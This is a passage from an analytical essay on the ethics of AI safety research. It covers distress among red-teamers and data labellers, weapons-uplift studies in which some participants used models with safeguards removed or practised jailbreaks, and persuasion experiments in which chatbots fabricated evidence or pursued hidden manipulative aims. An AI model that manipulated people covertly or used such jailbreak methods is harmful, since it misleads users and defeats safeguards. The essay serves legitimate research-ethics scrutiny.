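Participants also described benefits. They felt proud when an attack worked, thought their experience let them ask questions that outsiders would miss, and hoped to protect other people from the same prejudice. Fourteen of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a sense of agency and empowerment. The interviews support that reading, but neither self-esteem nor positive emotions rose on the scales. People may also describe an experience more favorably when they are talking to the researchers who arranged it.

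The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of red-teaming from the effect of reading the stereotypes or answering questionnaires about them. It also didn't follow up with participants, so it can't show whether any distress lasted. No participant reported sustained distress to the researchers, which is reassuring but doesn't replace a follow-up survey. A better study would randomly assign some people to red-team a chatbot for stereotypes about their own group, some to do so for stereotypes about another group, and some only to read the transcripts, then test them all again a month later.

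Research on content moderators covers more people and longer exposure. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 moderators by Spence and others in which 93.1 per cent had moderate to severe distress. Moderators who saw disturbing material more often were more distressed. Pendse and colleagues introduce the 93.1 per cent figure with "only", which is odd for so high a share, so the figure needs checking against the original survey. Even if it is right, it would be a poor estimate for red-teamers, who typically spend fewer hours with such material.

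### Raters in Nairobi and the lawsuits that followed

The best-known complaints from raters concern text that OpenAI needed to build a filter for ChatGPT. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company whose workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. About three dozen people did the work and took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour.

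Workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama put the number at 70 and said people could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. They could attend counselling, but described the sessions as rare and unhelpful because of pressure to get through more text. Sama disputed this and said it offered individual and group therapy with licensed professionals. Sama ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early.

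Two groups can experience similar material very differently. Anthropic's reviewers could skip a conversation and chat with the researchers, while the workers in Nairobi described a quota and little time to recover. These accounts suggest that working conditions matter as much as the text, although four interviews can't establish how many of the Nairobi workers fell ill.

In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on content for ChatGPT, Facebook and TikTok met in Nairobi and voted to form a union. Former raters on the OpenAI project petitioned Kenya's parliament that July to investigate their treatment.

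The main Kenyan court cases concern people who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, rather than the ChatGPT raters. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022, and more than 180 others brought a case the following year. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it, but the Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the cases could go ahead. Later that year, the moderators' lawyers filed medical reports diagnosing more than 140 of their clients with PTSD. A doctor's diagnosis is stronger evidence than a survey response, but people who sue over psychological injury are more likely than their colleagues to be ill.

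In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by American moderators, without admitting wrongdoing. In January 2025, several contractors who wrote and rated text for AI developers made similar claims in a lawsuit against the data company Scale AI, filed in a federal court in California (Schuster v. Scale AI). They alleged that the company had injured them psychologically by having them work on disturbing prompts about subjects such as suicide and child abuse without adequate protection. Scale replied that it gave notice of sensitive content, let people opt out at any time, and offered wellness programmes.

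These allegations and denials do not establish whether the safeguards worked, but the case shows why a contractor's legal status matters after an injury as well as before it. American employees can usually claim compensation for a workplace injury without proving fault, although many states restrict claims for purely mental injuries. Contractors generally have to prove negligence, which is difficult when the injury is invisible and the industry has no agreed standard of care.

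### Which protections work

Developers can choose from many protections, but hardly anyone has tested them on red-teamers, so the evidence is mostly indirect. Kim and colleagues used several together and acknowledge that they did not compare the effects of each.

**Trauma screening** aims to exclude people whom the work is especially likely to harm. Kim and colleagues gave applicants a questionnaire about PTSD symptoms and excluded anyone who reported a symptom from one group (sleep disturbance, emotional numbness, dissociation and constant alertness). They excluded seven applicants on this basis and gave them information about counselling. Nobody knows whether those seven would have fared worse than the participants.

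Screening may also exclude the people who know most about the harm. Someone who still loses sleep over years of discrimination may recognise a veiled insult that others would miss. If developers routinely exclude such people, their models may remain worst at handling the most damaging prejudice, and studies of red-teamers will underestimate the distress it causes.

Kim's team was probably still right to exclude them. The seven lost a small payment and a chance to contribute, and the researchers could not promise to look after them for long. A company hiring for months of work should be slower to exclude anyone. Applicants who need the money have a reason to hide their symptoms, and disability law may limit what an employer can ask about them. The company could instead use the answers to offer applicants a safer role, such as helping to define harmful replies or explaining to the red team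 how insults are typically disguised. A clinician could exclude only those with severe symptoms.

Opt-outs let people avoid what they know will upset them. Ganguli's red-teamers chose their own topics, and Kim's participants could stop at any time with full pay. One of the 20 asked to stop ten minutes early. Neither study had a comparison group without these choices. In *AURA*, 24 of the 67 respondents could turn off video but never did, so developers can't assume that people will use a protection just because it exists. People may need to see the material to judge it, or may feel they are expected to cope.

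**Limits on hours** have somewhat better support. Zhang and colleagues found that people slept worse if they worked more hours at a stretch (a correlation of 0.43) or had more exposure over the week (0.36). Each measure is associated with a modest share of the variation in sleep, about 18 and 13 per cent respectively. The survey can't show that long hours caused the bad sleep, but it would be surprising if they had no effect. Kim's results suggest that even 45 minutes can be upsetting, so a limit reduces exposure without making the work harmless. Most of Kim's participants wanted longer sessions, which is another reason to apply a limit to everyone.

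**Rotation** moves people between tasks. Pendse and colleagues borrow it from research on social workers, where the aim was to prevent exhaustion from monotonous cases, and they cite no trial with red-teamers. Someone who switches from racist abuse to child abuse content has more varied work but still gets no break from disturbing material. So rotation probably helps most when the next task is harmless, in which case it works much like a limit on hours.

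Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers **step out of role** as actors do, by logging out of an account used only for attacks or talking afterwards about what it was like to play a bigot. This needs few resources and addresses moral injury better than blurring images does, but nobody seems to have measured its effect on red-teamers. Kim's team followed the task with a short guided meditation and, after an interview, a debriefing that presented discomfort as a normal reaction. Participants completed their final questionnaires before both steps, so their answers can't show whether either one helped.

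Counselling is the protection companies mention most readily. All 67 respondents to the *AURA* survey had access to professional support, and 48 used it, including 5 of the 9 red-teamers. Respondents rated its usefulness 3.9 out of 5, slightly below disconnecting from work, at 4.1. One interviewee called the sessions a waste because they were not allowed to discuss problems from outside work.

Another study by Spence and others, which Pendse and colleagues cite, found that moderators were less distressed where counselling was available, but not significantly less distressed if they used it. The second result could hide a benefit, because the people who seek counselling are often those who feel worst. Low use is also easy to misread. Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers who took it as a sign that a red-teaming event was safe when nobody consulted the on-call therapists. Moderators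 in earlier research avoided counsellors because they feared that their employer would find out or that their stories would traumatise the counsellor.

**Peer contact** has the most consistent support, though it is still modest. Spence and others found that moderators who talked to their colleagues were less distressed, although people who feel well may simply be more sociable. One of the red-teamers in *AURA* valued group therapy because it showed that others were having the same experience. Peer contact takes few resources, and Ganguli's team arranged it even for freelancers by limiting the review task to workers it could bring together on Slack. Secrecy terms can undo this protection if they leave people unsure what they may say to each other.

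Until better trials exist, a developer could reasonably start by limiting hours and giving colleagues paid time to talk. It should provide counselling whatever the trials show, because anyone the work has made ill needs treatment, even if counselling can't prevent the illness.

### Whether automation removes the harm

In automated red-teaming, one model writes the attacks and often another scores the replies, so no person has to imagine how an abuser thinks. If moral injury comes mainly from writing attacks, automation removes its main cause.

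People still have to check the results, however, and automation can give them far more to check. Suppose a red-teamer sends 60 prompts a day and 7 replies in 100 are harmful. She reads about four harmful replies a day. An automated system might send 10,000 prompts overnight and produce about 700 harmful replies, which would take her 167 working days to reach by hand. If a filter finds all 700 and passes them to a reviewer, she reads one harmful reply after another, with none of the dull ones in between. (The numbers are invented, but the concentration would occur with any filter that works well.)

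One reader per reply may not be enough to judge whether an attack succeeded. Ganguli's team gave each conversation to three reviewers, who often disagreed with each other and with the original red-teamer. The four of them scored 0.32 on a measure where 1 means complete agreement. Developers who want reliable judgements may need several people to read each of the worst replies, so removing one red-teamer could expose three more people to harmful material.

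Pendse and colleagues warn that automated systems may handle the familiar kinds of abuse and leave people with whatever is too strange or extreme to appear in the training data. Gillespie and colleagues add that a company that believes it has automated the work may spend less on the people who remain, because they are easier to forget.

Developers can avoid some of this harm through design. They could use a scoring model to classify obvious cases, such as graphic descriptions of torture, and ask people to check only a small random sample. Human reviewers would then mostly see borderline replies, mixed with harmless ones in short sessions. This would reduce their exposure to graphic material, but borderline replies can still be distressing. One of Kim's participants felt "helpless and full of despair" because the chatbot presented everything as fact and as an unchangeable reality.

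OpenAI wanted Sama's labels for an automated filter that would spare ChatGPT's users from reading abuse, but people in Nairobi had to read that abuse first to build it. Automated red-teaming also depends on people reading harmful text whenever its scoring model learns from human labels. The overall harm is smaller if a few people label text once and the model then spares many others, but the benefit goes to those others, and the labellers still need protection.

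## Dangerous knowledge given to study participants

Red-teamers and raters risk harm from what they read. A novice in an uplift study may leave unharmed but better able to harm other people.

Biosecurity researchers call this problem an information hazard, a risk that arises from true information being known or spread. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in 2011. Most information could conceivably help someone do harm, so *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) singles out a smaller class of "information hazards of concern", which someone could misuse, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. A complete and correct method for making a dangerous virus would belong to this class, while knowing how to keep cells alive in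 a dish is at most a hazard in the broad sense.

Advice on information hazards is mostly about publication, but an uplift study can spread hazardous information before anyone writes a paper. To test whether a model makes beginners more capable, researchers have to give some beginners the chance to gain that capability.

### Danger to strangers and burdens on participants

If a participant used what she learned in the study to carry out an attack, the victims would be strangers who never agreed to the risk. She can't consent on their behalf, so even a perfect consent form wouldn't protect them.

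Even participants who never misuse what they learn may learn things they would rather not know. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a 2026 study by researchers at Amazon and the company Nemesys Insights, 527 people wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Each participant received a profile of an invented attacker's life and path to violence, and wrote the plan in the first person as that attacker. The session lasted six hours, and about a third of the participants came back for another four hours. Similar role-play distresses some red-teamers, but the researchers report no measure of how participants felt.

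Participants may also have to keep the study's content secret. For OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 100 people answered questions about making biological threats. They were told during training not to discuss the content, post about it or save anything they produced. A participant who found the work upsetting might not know how much she could tell her partner.

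A study also leaves records showing that a named participant looked for ways to make a weapon. If an attack happened near her home two years later, the police might well want to talk to her. Researchers can reduce this burden by giving her a letter that confirms what she did and for whom, and by explaining in the consent form when they would give her logs to the authorities.

### Harmless stand-ins and separate tasks

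Researchers can limit what participants learn by replacing a dangerous task with a harmless stand-in or by splitting a dangerous process into parts that don't fit together.

In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues had participants work with a virus that does not cause disease, harmless bacteria, and human cells that had tested negative for pathogens. The tasks did not form a continuous sequence, so nobody carried out the whole process of making a virus. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and its materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

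In the Los Alamos pilot, ten employees tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. The paper on the pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argues that a protocol must be safe when it fails as well as when it works, because beginners make mistakes. A task with harmless ingredients is unacceptable if a likely error would combine them into something hazardous. The paper also recommends observing participants at all times.

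OpenAI's five tasks dealt with real biological threats, but each concerned a different agent and a different stage of the process, so participants could not combine their answers into a method for making any one weapon. In Amazon's study, by contrast, each participant planned a single scenario from obtaining materials to carrying out the attack. This gave participants the connected overview that OpenAI had tried to prevent, although nobody practised any of the steps physically.

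Participants given a stand-in for a dangerous task can still ask the model dangerous questions. In Hong's study, the AI group had models without safety classifiers for four hours a day over eight weeks, and a curious participant could have asked about real pathogens. The researchers logged the chats, but the risk mitigation they describe covers only the biological materials. Someone reading the logs each day could have noticed such questions in time to act.

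These precautions make a study less realistic. Researchers learn more about real attackers when a stand-in closely resembles the dangerous task, but participants also learn more that they could use in an attack. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that separate tasks make their results harder to compare with the real world. The Los Alamos researchers rank safety first among the qualities of a good protocol, above realism. That order seems right, because researchers can't take back what they have taught, whereas they can repeat an unrealistic study with a better design.

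### What participants learned

The results so far suggest that models help beginners much more with written problems than with laboratory work.

In Hong's trial, 4 of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) finished the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), but this difference could have been chance (p = 0.059). Pooling all five tasks after the trial, the researchers estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results make a very large effect unlikely but don't rule out a moderate one. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

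The smaller laboratory studies are even less conclusive. At Los Alamos, four of the five people with ChatGPT completed the procedure within two attempts, and a chemical test found the intended product for three of them. Three of the five people without ChatGPT completed it within two attempts, and the test found the product for two. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an eight-person pilot from 2024 that found no sign of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including people with only the internet, so practical skill may be less of an obstacle than many experts assumed, although the procedures were fairly basic.

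Written tests have produced different results. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI and SecureBio gave 57 novices written, multiple-choice and programming problems from eight sets of biology questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that people with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is a ratio of odds; accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. On three of the four sets for which the researchers had experts' scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. The advantage disappeared on a long virology problem for which both groups received the key scientific paper. The researchers suspect this was because participants no longer had to find the right source and only had to read it.

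OpenAI's earlier study found less uplift. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The two groups are hard to compare because only the experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. Anthropic later gave people up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon, and those who had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored much higher than those with only the internet. In Amazon's study, uplift met the study's criteria only for radiological attacks.

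These scores don't measure what participants can still do a month later. Zhang's team found signs that answers often contained text written by the model, and participants who pasted in an answer may remember little of it. So written tests probably overstate the knowledge participants leave with, unless they can keep their notes. Laboratory skill is likely to last longer. Across both groups, 95 of Hong's 153 participants successfully grew cells, though many biology students learn to do this too.

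Some participants also learned how to get forbidden answers from a model. OpenAI's training covered common jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The students spent a fair amount of time trying to jailbreak GPT-4. That skill is useful for almost any kind of misuse, unlike a fact about one pathogen.

### Who got in, and what happened afterwards

OpenAI described the strictest safeguards. It admitted only US citizens and permanent residents who had passed a criminal background check. Participants signed non-disclosure agreements and received training in confidentiality and dual-use research, which can serve both good and harmful ends. The experts worked at a secure site, where staff took away their phones and watched their screens.

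| Study | Tasks | Screening | AI access | Secrecy terms | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, 153 novices | Laboratory work with harmless materials | Age, English, little laboratory experience, safety training | Commercial models without safety classifiers, in study hours only | None described in the methods | Ended on the last day |
| Los Alamos pilot, 10 novices | Laboratory work with harmless bacteria | Existing employees without laboratory experience | ChatGPT o1 | None reported | None reported |
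| Zhang and colleagues, 57 novices | Written and programming problems | Self-reported background | Several commercial models | Not to share the questions | Not mentioned in the ethics section |
| OpenAI, 50 experts and 50 students | Written questions on biological threats | US persons, criminal background check | GPT-4, in a version without refusals for experts | Non-disclosure agreement | None reported |
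| Amazon's study, 527 novices | Written attack plans | Coursework, citizenship, age, affiliations | Pre-release model under a false name | None reported | None reported |

The word "vetted" can mean very different things. More than 2,000 people registered for Amazon's study, and staff manually checked whether each had the right amount of scientific education. The researchers report no check for criminal records or violent views, and they don't describe an ethics review or a consent procedure. Amazon may have taken precautions that it did not publish.

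Excluding people with criminal records probably does little damage to an uplift study, even though researchers want to learn what criminals could do with a model. The study compares people who have a model with people who don't, and researchers vet both groups the same way. Vetting would distort the comparison only if a model helped the excluded people much more or much less than the others, and a criminal record gives little reason to expect that.

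Other features of the samples matter more. Undergraduates made up 81 per cent of Hong's participants, and half of all participants studied biological sciences. OpenAI's students were more educated and experienced than it had planned, with a median age of 25. The Los Alamos researchers think a truly representative sample is probably impossible. They would rather find out how a model helps different kinds of people, which is still possible with a vetted sample.

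A stronger objection is that vetting rarely finds anyone who wants to commit an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one volunteer in a million is a would-be attacker, and that a check catches half of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless volunteers. Among 150 volunteers, the check would turn away seven or eight harmless people and have less than a one in 10,000 chance of catching an attacker. A simple check may still be worthwhile because an attack could be very destructive. But researchers should not treat a clean record as proof of good intentions, and they should give people they turn away a chance to correct mistakes.

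The most obvious gap is the lack of follow-up. Researchers could contact participants after three months and again after a year to ask whether the knowledge troubles them, whether secrecy has caused difficulties, and whether anyone has pressed them for information. They should not use these check-ins to look for signs of criminal intent, because people who suspected surveillance would stop answering and a person planning an attack would not admit it.

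### Does the long-range effects clause apply?

The Common Rule may prevent an institutional review board from weighing the danger to strangers, although the board seems the natural body to do so. Section 46.111(a)(2) excludes "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" from the risks a board considers, and gives effects on public policy as an example.

Read broadly, the clause covers everything anyone learns from a study. A participant who later used skills she learned in the study would be applying knowledge gained in the research, so the board would have to ignore that possibility.

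A narrower reading fits the text better. The same paragraph tells boards to weigh risks against the importance of the knowledge the research may produce, which plainly means its findings, and "knowledge gained in the research" most naturally means the same thing. What a novice learns in the laboratory is an effect of the experiment on her, like a drug's side effects. The resulting harm also need not be long-range, since she could misuse that knowledge the following week. The clause was meant to stop boards from blocking research because they disliked where its conclusions might lead, and a board can ask what participants will be able to do when the study ends without judging those conclusions.

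Even if the narrower reading is correct, it does not give boards a clear duty to consider people outside the study. The approval criteria require that risks *to subjects* be reasonable, and the victim of an attack is not a subject. A board can certainly weigh the burdens on participants, including legal suspicion and unwanted knowledge. The regulation probably allows but does not require a board to ask about the danger to everyone else. No official interpretation for this kind of study seems to exist, so a cautious board could decline to discuss the most serious risk and still believe it had followed the law.

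### Who else could judge the risk

Active Site had an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews work with organisms and genetic material and can confirm that the laboratory is safe. But such committees mainly look at what participants handle, so a study that gave a novice harmless materials and an unrestricted model could pass their review.

Active Site's advisory board advised on the study's design and authorised publication. Its members had the right expertise to ask what knowledge participants might take away from the study. Hong and colleagues mention the board's ethical assessment only in connection with publication, so it is unclear whether the board considered this question.

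Atanda and colleagues wrote their framework for RAND, the research organisation where they work, because many of its projects fall outside US government rules on dual-use research. Reviewers score the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales, and a grid converts the two scores into one of four risk levels. Low-risk work goes ahead without restriction, riskier work may go ahead if the authors withhold sensitive methods or data, and extreme cases may stop. Reviewers make these judgements before, during and after a project, and an independent body oversees them.

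Reviewing a project before it starts is especially valuable for an uplift study, because a publication review comes too late to control what participants learn. The five-point scale is less suitable, because chances of one in a thousand and one in a billion would probably both get the lowest probability score, though the difference could decide whether a study is acceptable.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that third party. This lets the third party check a claim without teaching every reader how to repeat the test. OpenAI withheld its task list and scoring guide, which protected the public but made its results harder to examine.

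Zhang and colleagues published only aggregated results. They acknowledge that even these could draw malicious people's attention to what models can do, but argue that concealing the results would leave governments and biosecurity experts unprepared. That is a reasonable argument for publishing the size of an effect, but a much weaker one for publishing which prompts worked or exactly which steps beginners could not complete.

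A review panel for uplift studies could combine these approaches. It would need a biosecurity specialist, someone who knows the model, and someone to represent participants. It should have the power to change the tasks before recruitment starts, and none of its members should work for the developer or the funders.

### The case against these studies

Someone who thinks researchers should not run such studies at all could argue from four premises:

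1. An uplift study gives some participants a dangerous ability.
2. One of them might use it.
3. They would not have acquired it otherwise.
4. The evidence is not worth the risk.

Stand-in tasks make it less likely that participants gain a dangerous ability, but they don't rule it out. In Hong's study, only nine of the 153 participants finished the core tasks, and none of the tasks involved a dangerous virus. But the researchers chose those tasks because they resemble the steps an attacker would need to take. If the tasks are realistic enough to inform policy, some of what participants learn could carry over to a real attack.

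Defenders of these studies can answer fears of misuse by pointing to vetting and to the rarity of such attacks. The incident database used in Amazon's study contains 89 biological plots with an apparent intent to release an agent, a tiny number compared with the millions of people who have studied biology. However, because participants volunteer, an advertisement offering beginners a laboratory and an unrestricted model could attract someone who intends harm. Participants who have good intentions now may also lose them years later.

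The third premise, that participants could not have learned this elsewhere, looks false in many cases. OpenAI found that detailed and dangerous biological information was easier to find online than it had expected. Zhang's team found that 89.6 per cent of participants with access to models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. Some may have met refusals without mentioning them, but the result suggests that much of this help was already available.

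The argument that participants could have learned the information anyway works best for studies that find no uplift. If a study finds a large effect, the AI group received help that the internet could not provide. If the researchers also switched off the safety classifiers, ordinary customers could not have got the same help from the model. Researchers don't know the result when they ask for approval, so they can't rely on this argument to justify the study.

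The best defence of these studies is the evidence they produce. After Amazon's study found radiological uplift, the developer changed the model's training and content filters before release, and a new test no longer found uplift above the threshold. Forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group in Hong's trial would finish the core tasks, but far fewer did. Without a laboratory trial involving people, policymakers would have had to rely on exam scores, which probably overstated the danger at the time.

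A study that teaches participants dangerous information is valuable only if it can answer its question. OpenAI kept its sample small partly to limit how many people learned about biological threats, so its study could detect only very large effects. Exposing 100 people for an unclear answer may be worse than exposing 300 for a clear one, or exposing nobody. Researchers should therefore start with tests that teach no one anything new, such as testing the model alone or asking specialists to judge its advice. They should recruit novices only if resolving the remaining uncertainty could change a decision.

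The case against uplift studies is sound when the tasks together form a usable plan, nobody screens the participants, or the sample is too small to give a conclusive result, but it does not justify banning all such studies.

### A hypothetical calculation

An invented example shows which facts matter most. Let *n* be the number of participants, *p* the chance that any one of them will ever attempt an attack, *s* the amount by which the study raises that person's chance of success, and *L* the number of deaths if the attack succeeds. The expected number of deaths that the study adds is:

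*n* × *p* × *s* × *L*

Suppose a study has 150 participants, one person in a million would attempt an attack, the study raises an attacker's chance of success by one in a thousand, and a successful attack kills a million people. The study would then cause 0.15 expected deaths. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| Vetting removes half of the would-be attackers | 0.075 |
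| Would-be attackers are ten times as common among volunteers | 1.5 |
| Harmless stand-ins cut the increase in success to one in 10,000 | 0.015 |
| A successful attack kills 1,000 people | 0.00015 |

Only the number of participants is known. The number of deaths has the widest range, so two people who agree about everything else will give estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand or more if one imagines a pandemic and the other a local poisoning.

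Past plots provide only limited evidence about this risk. None of the 89 biological plots in the database caused 100 or more casualties. If the plots were independent and similar, the chance of such an outcome would be below about 3 per cent per plot, with 95 per cent confidence. But these records mostly predate capable models, and they can't show how much a few weeks of training would add to the risk.

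The calculation changes when it includes what happens if nobody runs the study. Suppose the developer would otherwise release the model to *N* users, of whom a share *p′* would attempt an attack, and the model would raise each attacker's chance of success by *s′*. Let *c* be the chance that the study leads the developer to prevent this. The study saves more lives than it costs, on average, if:

*c* > (*n* / *N*) × (*p* / *p′*) × (*s* / *s′*)

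The number of deaths cancels out because a deadlier attack increases both sides of the comparison by the same factor. With 150 participants and 10 million users, *n* / *N* is 0.000015. Suppose, pessimistically, that would-be attackers are ten times as common among participants as among users, and that a participant gains 100 times as much help as a user. The study would then need only a 1.5 per cent chance of preventing the harm from release.

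This justification depends on whether the developer will act on the result. If the developer would add strong safeguards anyway, *c* is close to zero and the justification fails. Anthropic turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. After a decision like that, another study needs a different justification, such as showing whether the safeguards are needed or whether they work. If a developer would release the model whatever the study found, *c* is also zero, and participants would have taken on dangerous knowledge without affecting the decision.

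The inequality also gives equal weight to deaths a study causes and deaths it prevents. Many people think it is worse to train an attacker than to fail to stop one. They could require the expected benefit to be several times the expected harm, and a well-designed study could still pass with the numbers above.

### As models improve

Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with a model released in 2026. Evidence that beginners gained little in the summer of 2025 therefore gives a board considering a new trial only weak reassurance about what beginners could do now.

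A stronger model raises both the risk and the value of a study, because participants may learn more from it and so may users after release. The balance between the two could stay the same while the possible harm from a single study grows. That is a reason to improve the safeguards for participants each time the models improve, even if the last study passed review easily.

Models can also change during a trial, as they did twice in Hong's. The new releases kept the trial up to date, but they meant the researchers could not fully assess the risk at the start. A future protocol could require a quick biosecurity check before participants use a newly released model without its classifiers.

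Researchers could borrow the gradual approach of early drug trials. They would begin with a few screened participants and a harmless task, have an independent panel review the results, and recruit more people only if the question remained open. If the first 20 people using a model succeeded at a task that almost nobody managed without one, the panel could stop the trial. A larger sample would measure the effect more precisely, but the developer would already have reason to act, and every further participant would gain dangerous knowledge.

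## Deception, debriefing and lasting belief change in persuasion experiments

A persuasion experiment can leave participants with a false belief or a new political opinion, whereas an uplift study can teach them something dangerous. Participants in the experiments described here agreed to take part, unlike people whom researchers try to persuade without telling them. However, agreeing to chat with an AI model does not necessarily mean agreeing to be misled by it.

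### Four things a participant may meet

Investigators deceive a participant when they deliberately give her a false belief, or deliberately rely on one she already has. A chatbot study may expose her to:

- open persuasion, in which she knows that the chatbot is arguing for one side;
- withheld information, such as whether her partner is a person or a machine;
- false statements about the subject under discussion;
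- a hidden aim, in which the chatbot seems to be helping her but is steering her towards a choice that someone else has picked.

Open persuasion is not deception, however well it works. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied something close to purely open persuasion in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The consent form explained that participants might talk to an AI model, and anyone who reads several minutes of argument for one policy can probably tell that it is meant to persuade them. When the researchers told models to rely on facts and evidence, participants' views moved an average of 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group.

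Many of those facts were wrong. A second model checked 466,769 claims and rated 19 per cent of them more false than true. In most of the study the researchers had not asked for falsehoods, so this was not deception. But anyone who repeats the experiment can now foresee false claims, and a participant who believes an invented statistic is just as misinformed if nobody intended it. In one arm the researchers told a model to use fabricated information. This raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points and did not make the model more persuasive, so another team studying policy arguments would have little reason to repeat the instruction.

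Withholding information is harder to classify. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people exchange messages with an AI model or a human persuader. The human persuaders were crowdworkers, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI models moved opinions by about 14 points and the debaters by about 8. The researchers did not tell people whether their partner was an AI or a human. They also did not ask people to guess, because most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones.

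Not telling a participant whether her partner is a person or a machine is deceptive if she naturally assumes it is a person and the study depends on that assumption. If she knows that it could be either, she has no false belief and is not being deceived. A consent form could make this clear by saying that some partners are AI models and that participants will find out at the end which kind they had. Everyone would read the same statement, so the comparison between humans and machines would probably still be valid. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

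Researchers who arrange for participants to be told falsehoods are plainly deceiving them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued either for or against it, and in three of the four experiments its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. One participant wondered whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After the model supplied fabricated evidence, this person's confidence in the theory rose from 49 to 99 per cent.

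Participants knew they were talking to an AI model, and the consent form warned that information in the study might not be accurate. But that warning is true of any chatbot, and it does not tell participants that the researchers may have instructed this one to mislead them. A more explicit form could say, "Some participants will talk to a chatbot that we have told to argue for false claims." This might put people on their guard and shrink the effect researchers want to measure. However, the effects in this study were large despite the milder warning, so a team could reasonably pilot the more explicit one before ruling it out.

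### Manipulation without lies

Two studies gave chatbots a hidden aim. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to imagine themselves in everyday situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or quarrelling with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The instructions for a manipulative agent awarded it 100 points for steering a participant to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones, and none for the good one.

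In the financial scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in about 61 per cent of cases with the manipulative agent and 28 per cent with a neutral one (36 per cent in the paper's abstract). In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Most participants thought the manipulative agent was helpful.

*The Hidden Puppet Master*, by Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), came closer to ordinary use. Its 1,035 participants picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness, and discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In some conditions the model had a hidden incentive, such as making the person depend on it or spend more money. In others it secretly pursued something good for the person, or had no hidden incentive. Some versions of the model also had details about the participant's background, values and personality.

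Shen and colleagues follow philosophers who define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's beliefs, desires or emotions and steers them away from rational thinking. This definition doesn't require a lie. For example, a financial adviser who secretly earns a commission can recommend a fund using only accurate statements. His client still loses something, because she would have listened differently or gone elsewhere if she had known.

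One of Sabour's manipulative agents had a list of psychological tactics, and fabricated information accounted for only 3.9 per cent of its replies in the financial scenarios and 1.9 per cent in the emotional ones. It relied far more on making people feel good. In one of Costello's experiments, a model told to use only accurate and truthful arguments still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. It did so by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, a practice known as paltering.

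A hidden aim is therefore a form of deception even when every sentence is true, because the participant has a false belief about her adviser's purpose. This also applies to Shen's conditions in which the aim is benevolent. A chatbot that secretly nudges someone towards a healthier life may do her good, but she has had no chance to decide whether she wants to be nudged. She needs the same explanation afterwards as someone the chatbot tried to exploit.

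### The exemption for benign interventions

American researchers who run such studies may not need full ethics review. Section 46.104(d)(3) of the Common Rule exempts research on "benign behavioral interventions" if it meets these conditions:

1. The subjects are adults who agree beforehand to the intervention and to the collection of information, which investigators gather from their spoken or written answers or from recordings.
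2. The investigators record the information without identifying anyone, or its disclosure could not reasonably harm subjects legally, financially or in reputation, or a board carries out a limited review of the privacy arrangements.
3. The intervention is brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and not likely to have a significant adverse lasting impact, and the investigator has no reason to think that subjects will find it offensive or embarrassing.
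4. If the research deceives subjects about its nature or purposes, they have authorised this by agreeing to take part after learning that they would be unaware of, or misled about, those things.

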